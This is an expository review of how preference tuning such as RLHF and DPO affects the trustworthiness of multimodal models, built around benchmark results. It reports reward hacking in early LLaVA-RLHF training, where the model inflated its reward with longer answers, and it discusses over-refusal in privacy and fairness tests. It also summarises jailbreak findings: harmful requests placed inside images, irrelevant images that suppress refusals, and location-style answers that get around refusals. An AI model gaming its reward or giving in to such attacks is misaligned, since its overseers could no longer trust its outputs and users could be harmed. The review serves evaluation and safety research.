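# Safety and trustworthiness of multimodal models beyond reinforcement learning from human feedback

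## Multimodal models, preference training and the five aspects of trustworthiness

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or audio as input. A user can give it a photograph, a chart or a scanned letter, ask a question about it and get an answer in text. Researchers call the model trustworthy if its answers are true to the image, hold up when someone has tampered with the image, cause no harm, treat groups of people alike and keep private details private. Many developers try to improve trustworthiness with preference tuning, in which a person or another model compares two answers to the same question and training makes the better one more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

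What preference tuning can fix depends on which parts of the model it alters and on what the comparisons record.

### From image to text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Images must also be converted to vectors. In most open models, a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the projector then converts those vectors to the length that the language model uses. The language model processes them together with the user's text and writes its answer one token at a time.

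Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the projector of their model LLaVA from a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the vectors from the vision encoder, $W$ is the matrix that training adjusts, and $H_v$ holds the resulting visual tokens, each the same length as a word's vector.

Its successor, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is the base model in many experiments on trustworthiness, and researchers still build on the design. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists its parts. The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. A two-layer projector converts each vector into 4,096 numbers for the language model, Vicuna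 1.5 7B.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, a later model from Alibaba, then enters the patch vectors into the language model's context like those of any other token. Typed and photographed sentences therefore both become vectors in the same sequence, which is how a picture can carry an instruction.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent model with largely the same three-part design. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring image vectors into one visual token. It also takes vectors from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so that fine visual detail reaches it by more than one route. For video, the model receives each group of frames with its timestamp written as text.

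Other developers have moved away from late fusion, in which an image encoder is attached to an already trained language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards early fusion, where images are part of the training from the beginning, and names Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples. *More Than Seeing* (2026) studies a variant in which a single network learns from scratch on mixed sequences of image patches and text, though the training loss counts only the text tokens. The language model in a late-fusion system may have learned to refuse harmful requests before it was trained on images, and the image training can disrupt those refusals. An early-fusion model does not learn to refuse before it is trained on images, so findings from LLaVA-1.5 about inherited refusals need to be tested again on early-fusion models.

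### The training order

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical four-step training process for late-fusion models. Developers pretrain the vision encoder, align the projector with an existing language model, fine-tune all the parts on instructions with example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. During alignment, they usually freeze the encoder and the language model, so only the projector's weights change.

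LLaVA followed a shorter version. Liu and colleagues first trained the matrix $W$ alone on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images, with the vision encoder still frozen. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its objective is imitation. For an example answer $X_a$ of $L$ tokens, given the image $X_v$ and the instruction, training raises

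$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i}),$$

the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it.

A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those example answers from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. Where GPT-4 guessed at something beyond the captions, LLaVA learned to copy the guess. SFT cannot correct this because it supplies only answers to imitate and never labels a fluent description with an invented detail as bad. In preference tuning, each training example includes an answer that the model should become less likely to give.

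In current models the last training stage is a mixture, and "reinforcement learning" in a technical report often means something other than learning from preferences. Training for Qwen3-VL began with 67 billion tokens for the projector alone, followed by a little over two trillion for the whole network. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 1.2 million samples came next, and then distillation, in which the model imitates the outputs of a stronger one. The reinforcement learning at the end has two parts. One uses about 30,000 queries from areas such as mathematics, coding and visual puzzles, where a program can check the answer. The other rewards the model for following instructions and matching human preferences. *VIVAS* (2026) reports a final stage of about 0.2 billion tokens, after some 2.4 trillion tokens of multimodal pretraining. It divides this final stage into perception, reasoning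 and general visual questions, none of which is about safety.

### RLHF in two steps

RLHF came to multimodal models from text-only language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it on GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt.

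The rankings train a reward model. This is a copy of the language model whose output layer gives a single number, the reward $r$, instead of the next word. With $x$ for the question, $v$ for the image, $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that a judge prefers $y^+$ with probability

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,v,y^+) - r(x,v,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

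Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,v,y^+) - r(x,v,y^-)\big).$$

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, the predicted preference is 73% and the loss is 0.313.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, so no particular value of $r$ means "acceptable". When both answers are bad, the less bad one is still preferred. In *MM-RLHF*, a set of 120,000 human-ranked pairs for multimodal models, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having annotators write a correct answer when all the answers to a question were equally poor.

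The second step trains the language model itself to collect reward, with a penalty for leaving its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,v,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x,v)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the model in training generates, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, if an answer has become 2.7 times as likely as under the SFT model (a log-ratio of 1), the penalty subtracts 0.1 from its reward.

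The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. Without the penalty, training can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. However, the penalty also keeps the model being trained close to its earlier behaviour, good or bad, wherever the comparisons don't strongly favour a change.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs several networks at once, and the model must keep generating new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to optimize the same objective without a separate reward model. This method, DPO, is now the basis for much of the research on multimodal models.

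The derivation starts from a known solution. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective above is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x,v) = \frac{1}{Z(x,v)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,v,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In practice $Z$ is too expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

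$$r(x,v,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v)} + \beta \log Z(x,v).$$

$Z$ depends on the question and the image and is the same for both answers. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model alone, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, write out for the multimodal case:

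$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,v)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,v)}\right)$$

Take a photograph of a kitchen with no sink in view and a request to describe it. The preferred answer lists what is there; the rejected one adds a sink. Set $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the preferred answer is +1, so that it is 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. The log-ratio of the rejected answer is −2, which makes it about 7.4 times less likely. The margin inside the brackets is

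$$0.1 \times \big(1 - (-2)\big) = 0.3,$$

and $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.554$. Before training, with both log-ratios at zero, it was 0.693. Had the two log-ratios come out the other way round, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss 0.854.

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model's current ordering is more wrong. In the example, the weight on the pair is $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.426$, and it would be 0.574 if the ordering were reversed. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate. Their experiments used text-only models of up to six billion parameters.

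DPO can improve the ranking of two answers while the absolute probability of the good one falls. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also differ by 3 and give the same loss of 0.554, although the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. The image enters the loss only as the condition $v$ in $\pi(y \mid x,v)$. If the wording alone distinguishes the good answer from the bad one, the loss can drop without any use of the image. *mDPO* (2024) gives examples of models that disregard the image after standard DPO.

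### Five aspects of trustworthiness

To measure what preference tuning improves, trustworthiness has to be divided into parts. The most detailed division for multimodal models is in *MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 32 tasks run on 21 models. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark, under the name MultiTrust-X, to 30 models and to methods for repairing them. The newest of the 30, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Both versions use the same five aspects of trustworthiness, with two sub-aspects each.

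| Aspect | What it measures | Sub-aspects | A plain test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Errors in what the model states | *Inherent deficiency*: it misperceives or reasons badly unaided. *Misguided mistakes*: a false premise, an illusion or a wrong image leads it astray | Is there a dog in this photograph? |
| Robustness | Whether answers hold up under unusual or disturbed input | *Out-of-distribution robustness*: paintings, infrared or MRI images. *Adversarial robustness*: noise or wording crafted to cause errors | Does the caption still name the object after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels? |
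| Safety | Whether answers cause harm | *Toxicity*: offensive or dangerous content. *Jailbreaking*: tricks that get round the model's refusals | Does the model decline a request for help with a crime when the request arrives as a screenshot? |
| Fairness | Whether answers put any group of users at a disadvantage | *Stereotypes*: agreement with social preconceptions. *Bias and preference*: judgments that favour a group or take a side | Does the model rate the person in this photograph as less competent if she is a woman? |
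| Privacy | Whether the model notices private data and protects it | *Awareness*: it recognises that something is private. *Leakage*: it gives the data away | Does the model hand over personal details when shown a celebrity's photograph? |

The boundaries between the aspects are partly a matter of convention. A caption that names the wrong object counts against truthfulness if an optical illusion caused the error, but against robustness if an attacker's noise did. A model's results on privacy awareness and privacy leakage can differ, because the first tests whether it recognises that a document contains private data and the second tests whether it withholds that data. Zhang and colleagues left out machine ethics because moral judgments vary between cultures, though some benchmarks for text models include it.

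Some of the 32 tasks pose a text-only problem and attach an image to see whether it changes the answer. For irrelevant images, the researchers used random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs, three of each, and averaged the results. In one example, the commercial model Qwen-VL-Plus refused to repeat a password from earlier in the conversation, but disclosed it when an irrelevant image was attached to the request.

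### How the tests keep score

Accuracy, the share of answers that match the label, is enough when a question has one right answer. Most tests for safety, fairness and privacy need a different measure.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of hostile inputs that produce the unwanted output, so lower is better. The unwanted output depends on the task. In a jailbreak test it is harmful text, while in a targeted attack on image captions it is a caption naming the object the attacker chose. The same ASR on these two tests therefore reflects different weaknesses.

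The refuse-to-answer rate (RtA) is the share of inputs that the model declines. RtA and ASR need not add up to 100%. When MultiTrust presented jailbreak prompts as images of text, the open model mPLUG-Owl2 refused 14.5% of them and the attack succeeded on 34.5%. In the other half of cases, the model neither refused nor produced the harmful content, presumably because it misread the image or went off topic. A model can therefore appear safe when measured by ASR because it is too weak to carry out the request.

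Eleven of the 32 tasks use the refusal rate, and all eleven treat a higher rate as better. A model that declined every input would get full marks for refusal on these tasks but none for recognising objects, where a refusal is a wrong answer. Whether a refusal is right depends on the request, and sometimes on who makes it. One privacy task rewards the model for declining to read out personal information from a picture, but someone who photographs their own tax form and wants help with it would see that refusal as a fault, which researchers call over-refusal. The fairness tests also reward the model for declining to choose between options on matters of ideology, culture or lifestyle. Most people would probably agree with that for a political question, but it is much less obvious for a question about hobbies.

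Free-text answers also need a judge. MultiTrust uses commercial toxicity detectors for offensive content, a specialised classifier or GPT-4 to decide whether an answer is a refusal, and GPT-4 to grade the quality of some descriptions. On a sample, GPT-4's grades correlated with human ones at 0.91. That is high, but a correlation measures whether two judges put answers in a similar order, and it would be the same if GPT-4 graded every answer one point higher. Such grades are therefore safer for comparing models than for deciding whether any one model is good enough.

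One fairness task asks the model to judge the professional competence of people in 626 image–question pairs. Instead of scoring each answer, it uses a chi-square test to check whether the judgments vary with attributes such as gender or age more than chance would explain. It reports the p-value, and higher is better. Since p-values also depend on sample size, a high p-value means that the test found no bias but does not prove that there is none.

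### What a preference label records

A judge who compares two answers can reward only the differences that the comparison reveals, and the instructions strongly affect the judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT prioritized helpfulness to the user when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The preference reward for Qwen3-VL covers helpfulness, factual accuracy and style. Its developers addressed harmful content earlier, by filtering it out of the SFT data.

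The MM-RLHF annotators used broader criteria. Over two months, more than 50 of them scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, which includes safety, privacy and fairness. They then ranked the answers overall. The training pairs come from this ranking, so each pair combines all three criteria into a single preference. Only 1,999 of the 29,997 questions, or about 7%, belong to the safety category, which further narrows the dataset's coverage.

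Some faults do not show up when a judge compares two answers to the same input, however careful the judge. Two replies about one photograph cannot show that a model rates women lower across hundreds of photographs. Nor can they show robustness, which is whether the answer stays the same when the input changes. Preference training on MM-RLHF also could not make the vision encoder itself more robust, because Zhang and colleagues kept it frozen in each model. If an attacker's noise changes the encoder's output vectors, it will change them in exactly the same way after training, and the language model can at most learn to handle the altered vectors.

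Invented objects and harmful instructions are easier for a judge to catch because they are visible in a single answer, but only if someone asks a question that draws them out and the judge checks the picture. Even then, the label rewards the answer the judge liked. This leaves open which of the five aspects such labels address.

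## Benchmark comparisons of released models

One way to look for the effect of preference tuning is to run released models through the same tests and check whether the preference-tuned ones score better. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with the 21 models of MultiTrust, some of which they chose for this purpose. Six come from the LLaVA family and four descend from MiniGPT-4 or mPLUG-Owl, two other early open designs, so closely related models differ in their language model, fine-tuning data or use of RLHF. Seven of the 30 models in MultiTrust-X are proprietary.

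### The MultiTrust leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues put every result on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the ten sub-aspects. OpenAI's GPT-4V came first with 78.3, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (76.7), GPT-4o (76.6) and Claude 3 Sonnet (72.8). The best open model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 66.3. Unlike most open models, it had safety training before release. LLaVA-1.5-7B came 26th with 48.5.

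Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a large lead over the open models. The other three proprietary models, Qwen-VL-Plus (63.5), Hunyuan-V (61.6) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (59.6), all scored below Phi-3.5-Vision, and five open models beat Gemini. The paper describes a gap between proprietary and open models, which is a broader claim than the scores support.

Proprietary models lead open ones most clearly in refusals. GPT-4V and Claude 3 declined to describe 69.5% of pornographic or violent images on average, while most open models declined none. Placing a harmful request inside the image, with no other trick, worked on InternLM-XC2 71% of the time and on LLaVA-1.5 80% of the time.

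More capable models tend to score higher on trustworthiness. Scores on MME and MMBench, two general tests of perception and reasoning, correlate with the trustworthiness average at 0.69 (0.60 for the original 21 models), so a linear fit accounts for a little under half of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). This probably overstates the relationship, because three of MultiTrust's seven truthfulness tasks adapt questions from MME, so some of the correlation is built in.

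The sub-aspects are mostly weakly correlated. The exceptions are truthfulness, toxicity and privacy awareness, which all depend on recognising what is in the picture. A model's hallucination score therefore does not reliably predict how it will handle a jailbreak or a stereotype. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) similarly found, using 1,343 questions about news photographs, that answers more faithful to the image were not reliably less biased. Cues about occupation and gender were especially likely to bring out stereotypes.

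Scores against adversarial noise seem to depend on the vision encoder. The noise cut most models' captioning accuracy from above 90% to below 20%. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, which have larger and less common encoders, scored 53.1 and 55.2 for adversarial robustness, against 28.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But Zhang and colleagues computed the noise on surrogate models and then applied it to the models under test, which makes it less effective against encoders unlike the surrogates. They warn that the advantage can disappear once an attacker adds the unusual encoder to the surrogates, so part of the score reflects how different the encoder is from the surrogates.

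### Two pairs of related models

Models from the same family come closer to a fair comparison than GPT-4V and LLaVA do. These are the MultiTrust-X scores for two such pairs:

| Sub-aspect | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-RLHF | MiniGPT-4-L2 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: inherent deficiency | 58.8 | 50.1 | 48.3 | 55.9 |
| Truthfulness: misguided mistakes | 53.9 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
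| Robustness: out-of-distribution | 74.1 | 70.5 | 63.0 | 74.9 |
| Robustness: adversarial | 30.8 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Safety: toxicity | 61.9 | 59.4 | 69.8 | 60.2 |
| Safety: jailbreaking | 39.5 | 35.9 | 74.5 | 33.4 |
| Fairness: stereotypes | 67.8 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 73.5 |
| Fairness: bias and preference | 39.5 | 39.1 | 37.5 | 51.8 |
| Privacy: awareness | 54.1 | 53.9 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| Privacy: leakage | 36.2 | 59.7 | 70.0 | 34.6 |
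| **Average** | **51.66** | **52.10** | **55.69** | **52.74** |

LLaVA-RLHF scores less than half a point higher overall than LLaVA-1.5-13B, and only because it does 23.5 points better on privacy leakage. It trails on seven of the other nine sub-aspects, including jailbreaking and, by almost nine points, unaided truthfulness. Without the privacy leakage score, LLaVA-1.5-13B would be ahead by about two points.

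Models score well on the leakage tasks mostly by refusing, so the gain might reflect care with personal data or just a greater readiness to decline. RLHF also isn't the only way to get it. LVIS-Instruct4V, a LLaVA variant trained with SFT on examples written by GPT-4V, also averages 52.10 and scores 52.3 on leakage. These results come from a few models with different fine-tuning data, so they are weak evidence about RLHF in general, but stronger evidence against trusting the average. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI, and Multimodal Systems* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting separate scores, with an override so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a critical safety failure.

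The other pair, MiniGPT-4-L2 and mPLUG-Owl2, is more informative. Both use Meta's Llama-2 as their language model, but it was kept frozen in MiniGPT-4-L2 and fine-tuned during multimodal training in mPLUG-Owl2. MiniGPT-4-L2 refused 79.5% of jailbreak prompts shown as pictures of text, against 14.5% for mPLUG-Owl2. It also refused to describe 34% of the pornographic or violent images, while mPLUG-Owl2 refused none. But when asked what was risky in a scene, mPLUG-Owl2 answered correctly 81% of the time, against 43% for MiniGPT-4-L2.

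Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training can improve perception while damaging the refusal behavior a language model already had. Poor perception does not convincingly explain MiniGPT-4-L2's refusals, since a model that cannot read a screenshot should give a confused answer more often than a refusal. But the two models also differ in their visual components and training data. And Meta released Llama-2 both with and without safety training, so the comparison is valid only if both developers started from the safety-trained version.

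### What an added image does to a text-only task

Images can also weaken refusals at the moment of use, as when Qwen-VL-Plus gave away a password once an irrelevant picture came with the request. In the full test, which asks for private details from earlier in the conversation, three models refused at these rates:

| Model | Text only | With an irrelevant image | With a relevant image |
|---|---|---|---|
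| MiniGPT-4-L2 | 100% | 66.8% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0% | 27.9% | 13.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call this a cross-modal impact. An image unrelated to the request halved LLaVA-NeXT's refusals, and a related one almost eliminated them. MiniGPT-4-L2's frozen language model refused every time on text alone, so multimodal training had not erased the behaviour, but adding visual tokens was enough to suppress it. A developer who checks refusals only with text could therefore miss most of the problem.

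All three of those models are old. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tested for a similar effect on stereotyping in 23 open models, up to Qwen3.6. It started with BBQ, a text benchmark of short scenes involving two people. One scene mentions a high schooler and an older adult, then asks who is out of touch with modern times. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown". The study generated pictures of 12,640 such scenes and compared how often each model chose "unknown" for the text and for the picture.

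Every model did worse with the picture. The share of "unknown" answers fell by 0.291 on average, with the smallest drop in Qwen2.5-VL-72B (from 0.950 to 0.852) and the largest in InternVL3.5-38B (from 0.909 to 0.384). The models therefore picked a person much more often with pictures, but a smaller share of those picks were the stereotyped person (73%, compared with 85% for text).

In a separate check, seven of the models each identified which person had the relevant attribute at least 90% of the time, so misreading the pictures does not explain the drop. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was among the most accurate, and it chose "unknown" for fewer than one picture in ten.

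Newer models also score lower on pictures than on text. The two Qwen3.6 models scored 0.938 and 0.956 on text but 0.800 and 0.542 on pictures. The weaker one on pictures is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, and Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this design may explain its low score. Their InternVL3.5 results make that doubtful, because the mixture-of-experts version dropped only 0.132 from text to pictures, while the dense 38B version dropped 0.525.

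Melange is a limited measure of fairness. "Unknown" is always correct, so a model that always gives that answer gets a perfect score. The pictures are synthetic. The answer options also change from descriptions of the people to their positions, left or right, which might itself affect the answers. *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs* adds scenes where the context does identify the right person, and reports that even proprietary models can fail to overcome a stereotype through reasoning in these scenes.

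Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues (2025), in *SB-Bench*, had already objected to the reliance on synthetic images. Their benchmark, whose 2026 version is called BBQ-V, covers nine categories of stereotype. Rezaei and colleagues object that SB-Bench does not guarantee that the two people differ only in the attribute being tested, and that its written character names reintroduce verbal cues. SB-Bench is more realistic than their benchmark but less controlled.

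### Requests for a location

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) used BBQ-V in one of the most recent comparisons, which covered five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many multimodal models can answer with a point or a box on the image, which an agent can click or a robot can move towards. The researchers asked each model every harmful question twice, once for a text answer and once for a location. The questions covered stereotypes, direct harm (such as where in a room someone could inject drugs unnoticed) and physical danger around robots.

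| Type of harm | Questions | Refusals, text (average) | Refusals, location (average) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, location | Gemini 3.5 Flash, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 659 | 62.9% | 19.4% | 74.1% | 7.7% |
| Stereotypes (BBQ-V) | 14,578 | 75.9% | 16.7% | 40.9% | 5.3% |
| Physical danger | 164 | 43.8% | 12.7% | 39.6% | 3.7% |

Every model refused less often when asked for a location than when asked for a text answer, for every type of harm. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 88.8% of the BBQ-V questions in text and then pointed to someone in 85% of them. A system prompt telling the models to refuse dangerous or unethical requests raised Claude's refusal rate for locations on BBQ-V to 66.8%, but every model given the prompt still refused less often for locations than for text.

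If anything, the scoring understates the gap, because Shayegani and colleagues counted a box around a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, which makes a model that is bad at locating things look safer than it is. One weakness is that Gemini 3.5 Flash judged all the answers, including its own. Even so, the differences are so large that it is unsafe to choose a model for a robot by its ranking on text answers.

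### Video

*Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the five aspects to video with 30 tasks and 6,955 clips. Some of the tests have no counterpart in still images, such as shuffling or dropping frames, or hiding a harmful segment in an otherwise harmless clip.

Of the 23 models, Claude 4 Sonnet came first, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Gemini 1.5 models. The best open model, InternVL2.5-78B, came fifth, just ahead of GPT-4o. Size was a poor predictor of rank, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B finished ninth and LLaVA-Video-72B fifteenth.

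The overall ranking hides large differences between aspects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked first on both parts of truthfulness but 19th at withstanding adversarial noise and 20th at recognising private content. Claude 4 Sonnet led on two of the three safety measures but came 21st on unfamiliar or noisy footage. It also refused fewer jailbreak attempts than its predecessor (58.4% against 78.8%).

Robustness to disturbed frames correlated negatively with truthfulness. This may be partly an artefact of the measure, because if a model makes little use of the order of events, its performance should drop little when that order is shuffled. Video-ChatGPT-7B ranked last on both parts of truthfulness but fifth on this kind of robustness.

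The cross-modal effect also appeared in video. Both related and unrelated clips affected how models handled harmful prompts, and the open models' handling worsened much more than the commercial models' did.

### How much of this is preference tuning?

A ranking of released models cannot show how much preference tuning contributed to their scores. GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 differ in size, data, architecture and every stage of training, and OpenAI may also filter its system's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know too little about proprietary models to explain their scores. The OpenAI and Anthropic models' lead would look the same whether preference tuning accounted for most of it or almost none. Comparing related pairs of models removes some of these differences but not all.

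Zhang and colleagues conclude in MultiTrust that RLHF, SFT on data from GPT-4V, better vision encoders and well-aligned language models each help to some extent, but that none brings an all-round improvement. Both RLHF and SFT depend on how well their training data represent the situations a model will meet, and skewed data can introduce bias. They later tested eight mitigation methods on a single base model, a design much better suited to isolating each method's effect.

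In 2024 they also proposed several remedies without testing them. Some would borrow from work on text-only models:

- retrieval augmentation;
- Constitutional AI, in which a model gives the feedback by following written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

They also wanted multimodal training to preserve the language model's existing refusals and keep its behaviour stable when an irrelevant image appears. Since no training set can anticipate every threat, they suggested continuing to test and improve models in changing environments, against other agents and against attackers who adapt.

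## Training experiments against hallucination

A before-and-after experiment starts from one model and changes only its training. Most such experiments on multimodal models target hallucination, and they share a few tests. In Object HalBench, the model describes photographs in detail, usually 300 of them, and the objects it names are compared with human labels. The main score is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades each answer from zero to six against a human-written one. In AMBER, the model describes about 1,000 images and answers a large set of yes/no questions.

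### Rankings, corrections and AI feedback

LLaVA-RLHF was the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. In MultiTrust, it did well on privacy leakage but trailed on truthfulness. To train it, Sun, Shen and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023). They asked crowdworkers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to use helpfulness only to break ties.

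Early runs suffered from reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without giving answers people would judge better. The reward model started as a copy of the SFT model whose hallucinations it had to detect, so it missed some of them. The model in training also raised its reward by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues addressed these problems with Fact-RLHF, which gives the reward model extra text about each picture, usually five human-written captions, to check answers against. They also deducted reward for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

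The original LLaVA-7B scored 1.3 on MMHal-Bench. Adding human-annotated questions and captions to the SFT data raised this to 1.8. Plain RLHF left the score at 1.8, although using a 13B reward model instead of a 7B one raised the model's grade on a general conversation test from 87.8 to 93.4. Fact-RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1, so more than half of the total gain came from the added SFT data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the two penalties.

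LLaVA-RLHF looks worse in later tests. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations in 46.6% of its image descriptions on the AMBER benchmark, against 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But LLaVA-RLHF was not trained from LLaVA-1.5, so this comparison does not show that RLHF made the model hallucinate more.

A ranking leaves open which words made an answer better. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators correct the wrong segments instead. They collected corrections for 1,400 prompts answered by Muffin, a 13B model. The average answer had 64 words and between two and three corrected segments. Each original and its correction form a preference pair that differs only where the original was wrong. Training then gives the changed tokens $y_c$ more weight than the unchanged ones $y_u$:

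$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $x$ includes the image, $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$, and $\gamma$ is 5. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrected tokens carry 20/80, or 25%, of the weight, compared with about 6% if all tokens counted equally.

On Object HalBench, the share of Muffin's descriptions that contained invented objects fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. Human evaluators, who looked for every kind of hallucination in 146 answers, found a smaller drop, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that drop came from SFT on VQAv2, a human-annotated set of short questions about images. This SFT used no preference data and brought the rate to 65.1%. Ordinary DPO on the corrections reached 57.5%, so the extra weighting lowered the rate by another two points, or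 three of the 146 answers.

Human corrections are expensive, so *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with feedback from open models. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model being trained, gives several responses to the same question. A language model splits each response into single claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question. LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a larger model from the same family, answers those questions, and the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. Training takes four rounds of 4,000 instructions each, with new responses from the updated model every round.

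The Object HalBench rate fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and the rate in human evaluation from 67.1% to 44.5%. Splitting the answers into claims made a large difference. When the labelling model graded whole answers, people agreed with 66.7% of its preferences instead of 96.7%, and training on them only reduced the Object HalBench rate to 53.1%. A stronger labeller was not essential, since training OmniLMM-12B on its own judgments of its own claims reduced its rate from 19.4% to 4.5%.

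### A loss that can ignore the image

DPO's loss can fall without any use of the image. *mDPO* tested this by training Bunny-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The model trained without images did slightly better on MMHal-Bench, so the images had contributed little to what Bunny learned from DPO.

Their remedy adds a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. With $v$ for the intact image and $v'$ for a degraded one, the added loss is

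$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,v)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,v')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,v')}\right).$$

In the earlier kitchen example, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the preferred answer had a log-ratio of +1. Suppose the model has learned only that annotators like plain lists. The log-ratio is then +1 for both the intact and the degraded image. The margin in the image loss is $0.1 \times (1 - 1) = 0$, and the loss stays at 0.693, its value before training. If the log-ratio is instead +1 with the intact image but −3 with the degraded one, the margin is 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.513.

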